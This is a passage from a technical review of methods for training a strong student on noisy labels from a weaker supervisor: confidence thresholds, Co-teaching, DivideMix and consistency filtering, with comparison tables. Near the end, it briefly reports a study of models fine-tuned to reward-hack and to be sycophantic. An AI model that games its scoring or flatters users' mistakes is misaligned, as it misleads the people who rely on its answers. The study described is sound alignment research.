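Dividing the variance by 4, a choice made for the experiments, makes the curve steeper. For example, if the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.2, labels with confidence of 0.85 or more count in full, while a label at 0.75 has a weight of 0.61, one at 0.65 has 0.14, and one at 0.55 has 0.01. As the model becomes more confident, the mean rises and the curve usually narrows, so labels well below the mean soon count for almost nothing.

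Chen and colleagues got worse results when they fixed the mean at 0.95 and the variance at 0.01 instead of estimating them, and also when they used a linear or quadratic curve. On CIFAR-10, estimating a separate curve for each class worked about as well as estimating a single curve when there were 250 gold labels, but much worse when there were 40, probably because the model then made too few predictions in some classes.

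### How much do the adaptive rules gain?

Several of these papers share a codebase, so we can compare their error rates directly. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. STL-10 has ten classes, and some of its unlabeled photographs show objects from other classes. FixMatch uses the fixed threshold.

| Dataset (gold labels) | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
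| CIFAR-10 (40) | 7.5% | 8.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (250) | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (4,000) | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (400) | 46.4% | 44.8% | 39.9% | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (10,000) | 22.2% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| STL-10 (40) | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.2% | 15.6% | 21.4% |
| STL-10 (1,000) | 6.3% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| SVHN (40) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
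| SVHN (1,000) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Adaptive rules help most when there are only about four gold labels per class, and they help little when there are more. On CIFAR-10, this is partly because FixMatch with 250 gold labels was already close to the 4.6% error rate of a model trained on gold labels for every image.

Some of the gains come from parts of the methods other than the thresholds. FreeMatch also has a penalty that encourages predictions to cover all the classes, and SoftMatch adjusts its weights for class balance. Wang and colleagues compared threshold rules without the penalty, on CIFAR-10 with 40 gold labels. The fixed threshold had an error rate of 7.5%. The running average reduced it to 6.1%, scaling the fixed threshold by class reduced it to 5.1%, and the two together reduced it to 4.9%. Most of the improvement thus came from adjusting the threshold for each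 class rather than moving the overall threshold. Combining the running average with FlexMatch's class rule gave an error rate of 8.4%, which was worse than the fixed threshold.

FreeMatch's good result on SVHN supports a fixed threshold more than an adaptive one. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 throughout training on this dataset because they found that low thresholds early on hurt the model.

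Differences between implementations can be as large as the gains. Sohn and colleagues reported error rates of 11.4% and 13.8% for two versions of FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 gold labels, but Zhang and colleagues got 7.5% when they reran it. Zhang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which explains only about half a point of the difference. Dash had lower error than FixMatch in every CIFAR-10 comparison in its own paper, but higher error in all three in the table. The FixMatch figures in the Dash paper came from Sohn and colleagues, not from new runs.

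These image models were small and trained from scratch (FixMatch's CIFAR-10 network had 1.5 million parameters), whereas a strong student has already had extensive general training. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-Base, a pretrained language model from 2018. On news topics with 40 gold labels, the error rate was 17.1% with FixMatch's fixed threshold, 15.5% with FlexMatch and 12.7% with SoftMatch. With 200 gold labels, the gap between FixMatch and SoftMatch shrank to less than a point. On both datasets of reviews rated from one to five stars, with 1,000 gold labels, the three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. The pattern is similar for images, but BERT-Base is tiny by current standards.

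### What carries over to a frozen supervisor

In all of these experiments the model labels its own data, so none of them tests a student that is stronger than its supervisor. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is usually a frozen model that labels the data once. Its answers and confidence then stay the same while the student learns, so the argument for a rising threshold does not apply.

Raising the threshold during training would have a different effect with a frozen supervisor. In semi-supervised learning, the retained share of labels can hold steady or grow as the threshold rises, because the model's confidence is rising too. A frozen supervisor's labels and confidence scores are fixed, so a higher threshold can only remove labels. Filtering can't improve later labels as it did in FixMatch, and a rejected example never gets a better label. A threshold of 0.95 that ends up keeping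 98% of the labels in FixMatch might keep far fewer from a weak supervisor.

If we apply the adaptive rules to the supervisor's confidence, they settle into fixed ones. FreeMatch's running average becomes a cut-off at the supervisor's mean confidence, apart from the class scaling, and SoftMatch becomes a fixed curve. These fixed rules could still be useful, since they need no gold labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a calibrated supervisor's mean confidence is 81%. A cut-off there keeps only the 95% group, for a signal of 4,050, whereas keeping the 75% group as well gives 4,500. SoftMatch's curve gives the 95%, 75% and 55% groups weights of 1, 0.74 and 0.004, for a signal of about 4,740, close to the best possible 4,820. The mean is a reasonable center for a smooth curve but a rather arbitrary place for a hard cut-off, at least when confidence is calibrated.

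A schedule that really changes during training has to depend on something other than the supervisor's confidence. It could depend on the data, for instance by starting with the most confident weak labels and adding the rest in rounds, as Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues do with pseudo-labels. Or it could depend on the student's confidence, as in the retraining step that Liu and colleagues propose.

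Dash's rule would also keep adapting, because it would depend on the student's loss during training. But its starting threshold comes from the loss on gold-labeled examples, and the student may have none. Averaging the loss over weakly labeled examples instead would include the high losses on wrong labels and make the threshold too lenient. Relying on the student's predictions also brings back the risk of confirmation bias, without the gold labels in every batch that help limit it in semi-supervised learning.

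## Can the student's own loss reveal the wrong labels?

A weak supervisor's confidence stays fixed during training, but the student's loss on each weak label changes as the student learns. At each step, small-loss selection trains the student only on the labels that currently have the lowest loss, assuming that most of the others are wrong. The method comes from research on noisy labels, where labels often have no confidence scores and the training data is the only evidence about which ones to trust.

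### Networks fit patterns before exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained small networks on two image datasets after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. A large enough network will eventually memorize every wrong label, but it learns the general pattern first.

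Early in training, wrong labels tend to have higher losses, probably because correct labels support one another. Training on one correctly labeled photograph of a horse lowers the loss on others, so many examples push the network in the same direction. A random wrong label has no such support, so the network has to memorize it separately.

Correctly labeled examples can also have high early losses if they are hard to learn. When Arpit and colleagues trained networks from 100 different starting points for one pass over data with its original labels, the networks almost always classified some examples correctly and others incorrectly. The explanation also depends on wrong labels being random. Errors that follow a pattern in the input also reinforce one another during training, and a network may learn them as early as it learns the correct labels.

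### Co-teaching, step by step

The best-known version of small-loss selection is that of Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*. They train two networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. For each batch of examples:

1. Each network computes its loss on every label.
2. Each network selects a share $R(T)$ of the batch, taking the labels with the smallest losses.
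3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

In epoch $T$, the share is

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the forget rate, the share of labels that each network eventually drops, and $T_k$ is 10 epochs. The networks keep nearly all labels at first, when they have memorized little, and drop more as the risk of memorization grows. Han and colleagues set $\tau$ to the true share of wrong labels.

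Suppose that a quarter of the labels are wrong, so $\tau$ is 0.25, and a batch contains eight yes-or-no labels:

| Example | Weak label | Correct? | Loss, network 1 | Loss, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | correct | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | yes | correct | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | yes | correct | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | yes | wrong | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| E | no | correct | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| F | no | correct | 0.40 | 0.50 |
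| G | no | correct | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| H | no | wrong | 2.30 | 1.90 |

Each network would drop only one label in epoch 5, but from epoch 10 on, each drops two. Network 1 drops G and H, and network 2 drops D and H. Network 1 has already begun to fit the wrong label on D and would continue to if it selected its own examples. Instead, it trains on network 2's selection, in which every label is correct.

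Network 2 now trains on D. Its loss there is high, so D pulls on its log-odds about twice as hard as it would have on network 1's (0.92 compared with 0.45). Han and colleagues argue that network 2 will reduce the error because networks learn correct patterns first. This is plausible if the two networks make different mistakes. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) supports that condition for small networks, concluding that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

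Han and colleagues tested the method on images with two kinds of artificial error. Random errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Paired errors all go to one other class, as if a labeler kept mistaking one animal for a similar one. The "one network" column here is for MentorNet, an earlier method, in a version where a network selects small-loss examples for its own training:

| Dataset and errors | All labels | One network | Co-teaching |
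|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% random | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, 50% random | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, 45% paired | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% paired | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% paired | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

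When errors are random, selection accounts for most of the gain and the second network adds little. On CIFAR-10 with paired errors, the second network accounts for more than half of the gain. Paired errors are closer to what a weak supervisor produces, but on CIFAR-100 neither method helps much with them.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of selection. The figures are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs, by which time the network trained on all labels has memorized many of the wrong ones. Stopping that network earlier would have narrowed the gap.

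### Later versions

*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) found that Co-teaching's two networks gradually converge, until the method is little more than one network selecting its own training examples. The paper's remedy, Co-teaching+, updates the networks on examples where their predictions disagree. JoCoR, the method in *Combating noisy labels by agreement* (2020), favors agreement instead. It adds the two networks' losses to a penalty for the difference between their predictions, then trains both networks on the examples with the smallest total. The reasoning is that two networks are more likely to agree on an example if its label is correct.

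Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, replace the fixed share with a statistical model of the losses. After a warm-up on all the labels, they assume that the losses come from two overlapping bell curves, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels, and estimate each curve's mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and share of the data $\pi$. The probability that a label with loss $\ell_i$ is correct is then

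$$w_i = \frac{\pi_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1) + \pi_2 N(\ell_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2)} ,$$

where $N$ is the height of a bell curve at $\ell_i$. For example, suppose the low curve has 70% of the labels, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the high curve has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Labels with losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 then have probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.11.

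Li and colleagues again use two networks, each training on the other's split of the labels into kept and rejected. In most of their experiments, they keep a label if its probability $w_i$ is at least 0.5, but blend it with the network's own prediction $p_i$ to get $w_i\tilde y_i + (1-w_i)p_i$. They replace the rejected labels with the two networks' average prediction, so those examples still contribute to training, as they can in semi-supervised learning.

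The mixture only works if the losses form two groups, and they may not when the label errors follow a pattern. Li and colleagues swapped 40% of CIFAR-10 labels for those of similar classes, such as cat for dog. During the ten-epoch warm-up, the network quickly overfitted the wrong labels, and its predictions became so confident that most losses were close to zero. The mixture could then no longer separate the two groups. Penalizing confident predictions during the warm-up spread the losses out again.

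### How many labels to drop, and from which class

The forget rate is a threshold in another form, and choosing it requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Han and colleagues used the true rate, which they knew because they had added the errors themselves. They also tried multiples of it on MNIST:

| Errors | Half the true rate | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
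| 20% random | 94.9% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 50% random | 75.9% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| 45% paired | 66.7% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |

Even dropping labels at the true error rate removed too few. This makes sense because the ranking is imperfect. If a network drops exactly as many labels as are wrong, every correct label it drops leaves a wrong one in. But with heavy noise, dropping labels at 1.5 times the true rate was almost as bad as dropping them at half the true rate.

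In weak-to-strong training, the share of wrong labels is one minus the supervisor's accuracy. A calibrated supervisor's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so it can be used to estimate this share without gold labels. If the supervisor is overconfident, the estimate is too low. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, the overconfident supervisor has a mean confidence of 96%, which gives an estimate of 4% wrong labels when 19% are actually wrong.

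Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* that a noise rate that is right on average can also be wrong for an individual batch. If a quarter of all labels are wrong, only 31% of random batches of eight contain exactly two wrong labels. This matters less for Han and colleagues' batches of 128, which would usually contain between 27 and 37 wrong labels. DivideMix avoids the problem by ranking the whole dataset at once, but this requires an extra pass over the dataset before every epoch. In *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, Zou and Xia (2026) keep a label if the network's internal representation of the example fits the labeled class better than any other class, which requires neither the noise rate nor the loss.

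Selecting across a whole batch can also drop more labels from one class than another. In the batch of eight, both labels that network 1 drops are "no" labels, because its losses on that class are higher overall. As a result, it drops the correct label on G and keeps the wrong one on D. If it dropped the highest-loss quarter of each class instead, it would drop the two wrong labels, D and H.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, ran into both limits when training networks to tell real events in the sky, such as supernovae, from image artifacts. They inserted artificial events into telescope images and labeled those "real". They labeled everything the telescope had actually detected "bogus", although some of those detections were real. Nearly all the errors were therefore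 in one class, and Co-teaching might drop correct "real" labels while looking for them. Their variant has a separate forget rate for each class. To test it, they mislabeled some of the artificial events as "bogus":

| Errors added to the "bogus" class | All labels | Co-teaching | Separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
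| 35% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

Separate rates clearly helped only at the highest noise level. At 15% noise, the model recognized 84% of supernova detections with separate rates and 92% without them, even though separate rates were meant to prevent such losses. The 4,820 test detections came from only 306 objects, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Separate rates also require more information about the errors, and Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set the forget rate using their knowledge of the errors they had added.

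### Labels that come from a model

Most of these errors are artificial. Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, used labels from a real model, OWLv2, which finds objects in images from a text description. They trained a smaller model to detect objects in driving scenes from OWLv2's labels. The scores here are mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding more objects and raising fewer false alarms:

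| Dataset | OWLv2 | Student, all labels | Co-teaching by image | Co-teaching by object | Student, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 32.3 | 31.1 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 90.3 |
| ACDC | 18.8 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 |
| BDD100K | 30.8 | 32.1 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 51.9 |

If we treat OWLv2 as the supervisor, Co-teaching that dropped individual objects raised PGR from −2% to 25% on KITTI, from 12% to 79% on ACDC and from 6% to 59% on BDD100K. Dropping whole images worked less well, probably because one image can contain both correct and wrong labels. OWLv2's errors are unlikely to be random, so this is encouraging evidence that small-loss selection can work when the label noise isn't artificial.

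This isn't quite a weak-to-strong experiment, though, because the student was trained from scratch and had only 21 million parameters, compared with OWLv2's 153 million. The Co-teaching runs also lasted 300 epochs, while the student trained on all labels had 200. Gold labels helped far more than better selection. On KITTI, replacing a quarter of OWLv2's labels with gold ones raised the score from 46.6 to 77.8, mainly because OWLv2 had missed some objects altogether, and a filter can't add missing labels.

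### What changes with a pretrained student

With a hard label, the student's loss measures how far its prediction is from the supervisor's label. This can't help identify wrong labels in a network trained from scratch until the network has learned something from the labels, but it may help immediately in a pretrained student. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments, the student already performed much better than its supervisor before any fine-tuning. The losses of such a student could be used to filter out many wrong labels at the first step. That may be the best time to compute them, since the student's predictions don't yet depend on the weak labels. Co-teaching's schedule instead keeps nearly all examples at the start.

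The risk is that the student rejects the labels that would have corrected it. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor is right on 700 and the student on 800, and their errors are independent:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | 560 | 140 |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 240 | 60 |

On a yes-or-no question, the student agrees with a label when its loss on that label is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If we keep only those labels, 620 remain, and purity rises from 70% to 90%. But every remaining label matches the answer the student already gives, so the filter has removed all 140 labels on which the supervisor was right and the student was wrong.

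Training on the remaining labels could still help, because they are more accurate than the student's answers as a whole (90% compared with 80%) and reinforcing them may change the student's answers to other questions. But the supervisor now contributes only by choosing which of the student's answers to reinforce. This is close to the self-training in the previous section and carries the same risk of confirmation bias. A lower forget rate would keep some of the 140 useful corrections that were rejected, but also some of the 240 wrong labels rejected with them.

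The filter also does worse if the two models share mistakes. Suppose 150 of the student's 200 errors are on questions the supervisor also gets wrong. The student then agrees with 800 labels, of which 650 are correct, so purity rises only to 81%.

Whether to trust the student's disagreement should therefore depend on how much more capable the student is than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues similarly found that a loss term reinforcing the student's own confident answers helped greatly when the gap between the models was large, but slightly hurt smaller students.

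Ranking soft labels by the student's loss would reject labels near 50% even when its predictions match them. If a label is 55% yes, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.69, which the student reaches by predicting exactly 55%. If the label is 95% yes and the student predicts 80%, the loss is only 0.29. Subtracting each label's lowest possible loss fixes this, because the remainder measures only how far the student's prediction is from the label.

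A second student may also be less useful than a second network was in Co-teaching. If both students are copies of one pretrained model, they start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. Suppose each fails to reject 20% of the wrong labels. Only 4% of the wrong labels get past both students if their failures are independent, but all 20% do if the failures are identical, and then exchanging examples doesn't help. Students with different pretraining would probably differ more, but this requires finding and fine-tuning two suitable models.

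### Evidence from text classifiers

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence on pretrained language models in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*. They fine-tuned BERT on two datasets with artificial label errors and on two sets of news headlines, one in Hausa and one in Yorùbá. The headline labels came from simple rules, such as assigning a text to "Africa" if it named an African country. About 50% of the Hausa labels and 33% of the Yorùbá labels were wrong.

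On English news topics with artificial label errors, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10% when 70% of the labels were wrong. On Hausa, where rules produced the labels and fewer were wrong, it fell by up to 35%. The losses help explain the difference. On the English data, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one more than 90% of the time. Loss was a much less accurate guide on Hausa and Yorùbá, where BERT fitted correct and wrong labels at similar rates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the rules' errors depended on the text, which made them easier to learn.

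They also tested four methods for handling noise, including Co-teaching with the true noise rate. The best method improved on ordinary training by less than 4% with artificial errors and less than 1.5% with rule-based ones, and no method won consistently. Ordinary training did well partly because they stopped it when accuracy on a separate set of noisy labels peaked. Early stopping relies on the same memorization order as small-loss selection, but needs no gold labels, forget rate or second network. Any test of small-loss selection in weak-to-strong training should include ordinary training with early stopping as a baseline.

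These results may not carry over to current students. BERT is small, the Hausa and Yorùbá training sets had only about 2,000 and 1,300 examples, and the labels came from rules rather than a weaker model. A more capable student might detect errors that BERT could not.

There may be no published experiment that applies plain small-loss selection or Co-teaching to a strong language model trained on a weaker one's labels. The closest is probably *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Qwen-14B learns from Qwen-1.8B. That method also relies on what the student knows, but it trains a separate predictor of whether the student can answer a question, so it doesn't test whether the raw loss would be enough to identify the wrong labels.

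## Does filtering by the weak supervisor's consistency work?

A supervisor's repeated answers can also reveal doubtful labels, because an answer that changes when only the question's wording or layout changes is probably unreliable. Guo and Yang built two methods on this idea, one that filters labels and one that reweights them. Both improved accuracy in most of their comparisons, but most of the improvement came from one dataset, and the experiments can't show how much of it was due to filtering.

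### From repeated answers to weights

Guo and Yang reorder the options in multiple-choice tasks and use GPT-4o to reword school mathematics problems. They then compare the supervisor's answers to all the versions by content, so "A" in one version may match "C" in another. Reordering can expose a fault that plain resampling would miss. A supervisor that favors the first option would keep answering "A", but "A" would stand for a different option each time, so its answers would count as inconsistent.

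Let $p_k$ be the share of the supervisor's answers that equal answer $k$. The filter measures uncertainty by the entropy of these shares:

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

In their example of the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the three distinct answers have shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the entropy is about 1.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The filter keeps a question if its entropy is at or below the median, which requires no gold labels. It keeps all the answers to that question, including minority answers.

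Reweighting keeps every question and multiplies the loss on each answer by

$$w_k = \frac{e^{p_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.2 ,$$

where the sum covers the distinct answers that the supervisor gave. In the example, "2%" has a weight of 0.16, and "5%" and "10%" have 0.42 each. The average over the five answers is 0.37. If the student's loss is the same on every answer, the question therefore contributes 37% as much loss as one with unanimous answers, which all have a weight of 1.

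Other splits of five answers work out as follows:

| Split of five answers | Entropy | Weight of each answer | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.37 |
| All different | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Reweighting also favors the majority answer within a question. In a 4–1 split, the minority answer makes up 20% of the answers but carries only about 1% of the question's total weight, so the result is close to a majority vote. With filtering, if the same question passes, the minority answer counts as much as each of the other four.

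### Does consistency pick out correct labels?

On all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, the accuracy of the weak labels fell steadily as entropy rose. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) also found evidence that more consistent answers are more likely to be correct, using eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and writing database queries. But *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that consistency can be high when a model is confidently wrong.

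Consistency under reordering partly duplicates confidence. *Maya a1* (2026) measured how often a model that chooses among listed options changed its answer when the options were reordered. The base model did so on 54% of questions in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. If a supervisor reports probabilities, a single query may therefore provide much of the same information as several reordered ones. Reordering would still catch the unstable answers to 8% of questions in the most confident third, which a confidence threshold would have kept.

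A consistency filter also tends to remove hard questions. *HARP* (2024), which introduces a set of difficult mathematics problems, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on five orderings of each problem's options and found that its answers were least consistent on the harder problems.

### The results

Guo and Yang used four tasks and four pairs of models. Their baseline is a student trained on one weak label per question, with the question in its original form. Each method has a full version, which trains on all the answers the method keeps, and a same-size version, which trains on a random sample of those answers as large as the baseline's training set.

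The first two columns of figures are accuracies, and the rest are changes from the baseline in percentage points. The supervisor is Llama2-7B, except in rows marked with an asterisk, where it is Mistral-7B.

| Task | Student | Supervisor | Baseline | Filter, same size | Filter, full | Reweight, same size | Reweight, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellaswag | Llama2-13B | 80.1% | 81.2% | −1.2 | +1.5 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
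| Hellaswag | Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 84.2% | +0.6 | +1.9 | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| Hellaswag | Llama3-8B | 80.1% | 78.6% | +5.5 | +7.5 | +3.6 | +6.2 |
| Hellaswag | Llama3-8B* | 89.4% | 86.6% | +0.8 | +3.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| MMLU | Llama2-13B | 40.4% | 44.4% | +0.2 | +5.6 | +3.6 | +3.7 |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 50.9% | 0.0 | −5.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | Llama3-8B | 40.4% | 44.8% | +2.3 | +2.8 | +6.2 | +5.7 |
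| MMLU | Llama3-8B* | 57.9% | 58.8% | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS | Llama2-13B | 79.0% | 67.2% | +14.1 | +9.3 | +9.2 | +12.4 |
| ETHICS | Mistral-7B | 79.0% | 73.4% | +8.2 | +8.6 | +1.9 | +7.4 |
| ETHICS | Llama3-8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | +19.9 | +20.4 | +10.1 | +17.3 |
| ETHICS | Llama3-8B* | 89.4% | 66.9% | +16.0 | +19.0 | +7.0 | +17.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-13B | 5.8% | 6.2% | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
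| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 5.8% | 5.9% | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama3-8B | 5.8% | 7.1% | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama3-8B* | 11.6% | 9.2% | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

The full version of each method beat the baseline in 14 of the 16 comparisons. But the full versions also trained on more data. If the supervisor answers $N$ versions of each question, full reweighting has $N$ times as many training examples as the baseline, and the full filter has about $N/2$ times as many. Guo and Yang don't report $N$. All students trained for three epochs, so more examples meant more training steps.

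The same-size versions are a fairer test. Without ETHICS, their average gain was 0.9 points for filtering and 1.1 for reweighting, about half that of the full versions. The student outperformed its supervisor in only 8 of 16 cases with same-size reweighting, 9 with the baseline, and 12 with same-size filtering.

The MMLU results show how much the amount of data can matter. With the full filter, Llama2-13B rose from 44.4% to 50.0%, while Mistral-7B fell from 50.9% to 45.8%. Both students had the same supervisor, so they presumably trained on the same filtered questions. With same-size training sets, one gained 0.2 points and the other didn't change. The large changes appeared only when the students trained on more answers to the same questions, so neither is good evidence about filtering. They may partly reflect variation between training runs, which we can't judge because Guo and Yang report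 no repeated runs or error bars.

### Why the gains on ETHICS are so large

On ETHICS, same-size filtering gained about 15 points on average and same-size reweighting about 7. The baseline was unusually bad on this task, with students scoring 6 to 23 points below their supervisors, so much of the gain only made up for this shortfall. In the last pairing, even the best student scored 85.9%, below its supervisor's 89.4%.

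This task is also a special case for the methods because each question has only two possible answers. These can be listed in only two orders, so the supervisor's two answers either match or don't. If they match on more than half of the questions, the median entropy is zero and the filter keeps exactly the questions with matching answers, which could be many more than half.

Reweighting instead keeps both contradictory answers to the other questions, each with a weight of 0.5. Their effects partly cancel in the full training set, but a same-size sample often contains only one of them. This may explain why reweighting gained about twice as much on ETHICS with the full set as with the same-size sample.

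### Why GSM8K tells us little

The GSM8K scores are low partly because the prompt puts the numerical answer before the explanation, so the model can't work through the problem before answering. Filtering out half of these labels can't make the rest reliable. If Llama2-7B was right on 5.8% of the questions it labeled, as it was on the test, then even a filter that kept every correct label would leave a set that was only 11.6% correct.

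The gaps are also too small for PGR to mean much. With Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B, full reweighting raised PGR from −243% to 85%, but accuracy rose by only 3.2 points, or about 42 test problems. That gain in accuracy is the only one of the 16 changes on GSM8K larger than twice its standard error, if we treat the scores as independent.

### The missing control

No student was trained on reordered or reworded questions without filtering or weighting, so we can't separate the effect of choosing reliable labels from the effect of changing the questions. Even the same-size filter produces a training set with about half as many distinct questions as the baseline, and roughly two answers to each.

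Changing the questions could help by itself. A student that sees the options in several orders is less likely to copy the supervisor's preference for a position. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's rewording may have made some problems clearer, since it was far more capable than any of the supervisors or students. Training on several answers to a question also resembles training on a soft label, which reduces the effect of an occasional mistake. This last benefit may be small, at least for reordering. In *Maya a1*, a confidence-weighted vote over an average of 4.1 orderings raised the base model's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%.

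Same-size reweighting is the closest thing to the missing control, because it samples from all the questions. Outside ETHICS, it gained about as much as same-size filtering, so filtering had no clear advantage over keeping all the questions and weighting them. On ETHICS, filtering gained twice as much, which suggests that removing inconsistent questions helped there.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows why such a control matters. Africa and Mani took models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave and trained them further on their own answers. Several of the methods chose those answers by some measure of consistency or confidence, while the control trained on a single answer per question, with no selection. The control reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 70% of runs, which was comparable to the methods under test. Most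 of the reduction therefore seems to come from training on generated answers, whichever ones are chosen.

Selection did matter for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. The control lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points, while choosing the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2. These models learned from themselves and were measured on misbehavior rather than accuracy, so the figures don't apply to Guo and Yang's students. But comparison with the same control can show that selection caused one effect but not another.

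### A comparison with equal budgets

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a related idea. They kept questions on which two weak supervisors agreed, and compared this with a random sample of weak labels of the same size. The accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice datasets:

| Student | Random labels | Labels with agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 49.0% | 49.2% | +0.2 |
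| OLMo2-7B | 69.3% | 70.9% | +1.6 |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 76.7% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2% | 59.7% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0% | 74.1% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 77.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 82.9% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.1% | −0.9 |

Filtering by agreement helped the larger OLMo2 students and hurt the larger Qwen3 ones, for an average gain of only 0.2 points. One possible reason for the difference is that the OLMo2 supervisor was less accurate (43% compared with 53%), so there were more wrong labels to remove. Agreement between two models isn't the same as one model's agreement with itself, but the 0.2-point gain is the better estimate of what a consistency filter adds when the amount of data is fixed. It is much closer to Guo and Yang's same-size results outside ETHICS than to their headline gains.

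### Later variants

No one seems to have independently replicated Guo and Yang's experiments, but later methods have developed the idea. Shi and colleagues filter by agreement among ten sampled solutions, which raised a Llama 3 70B student from 75.2% to 80.3% on GSM8K. Their supervisor wrote out its reasoning before answering, so its labels were far better than Guo and Yang's.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, use consistency to train a model that judges individual steps of reasoning about genes. Their weak labels come from an AI judge with three prompts and from trials that continue the reasoning from a step to see how often it reaches the right answer. They compute two scores for each step. The first is one minus the variance of its yes-or-no labels, so a 4–1 split among five labels scores 0.84 and a unanimous step scores 1. The second averages that score over the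 20 most similar steps to measure whether the labelers tend to agree on steps of that kind.

The steps fall into four groups, according to whether each of the two scores is high or low. Chan and colleagues choose examples so that the four groups are about equally common, and can then remove the loss on particular groups. They don't keep only the group with the most agreement because it contains many easy steps on which agreement is trivial. This addresses the problem of filtering out hard questions, but the method still uses gold labels. Both the judge and the trials use the correct final answer, so only the labels on the intermediate steps are weak.

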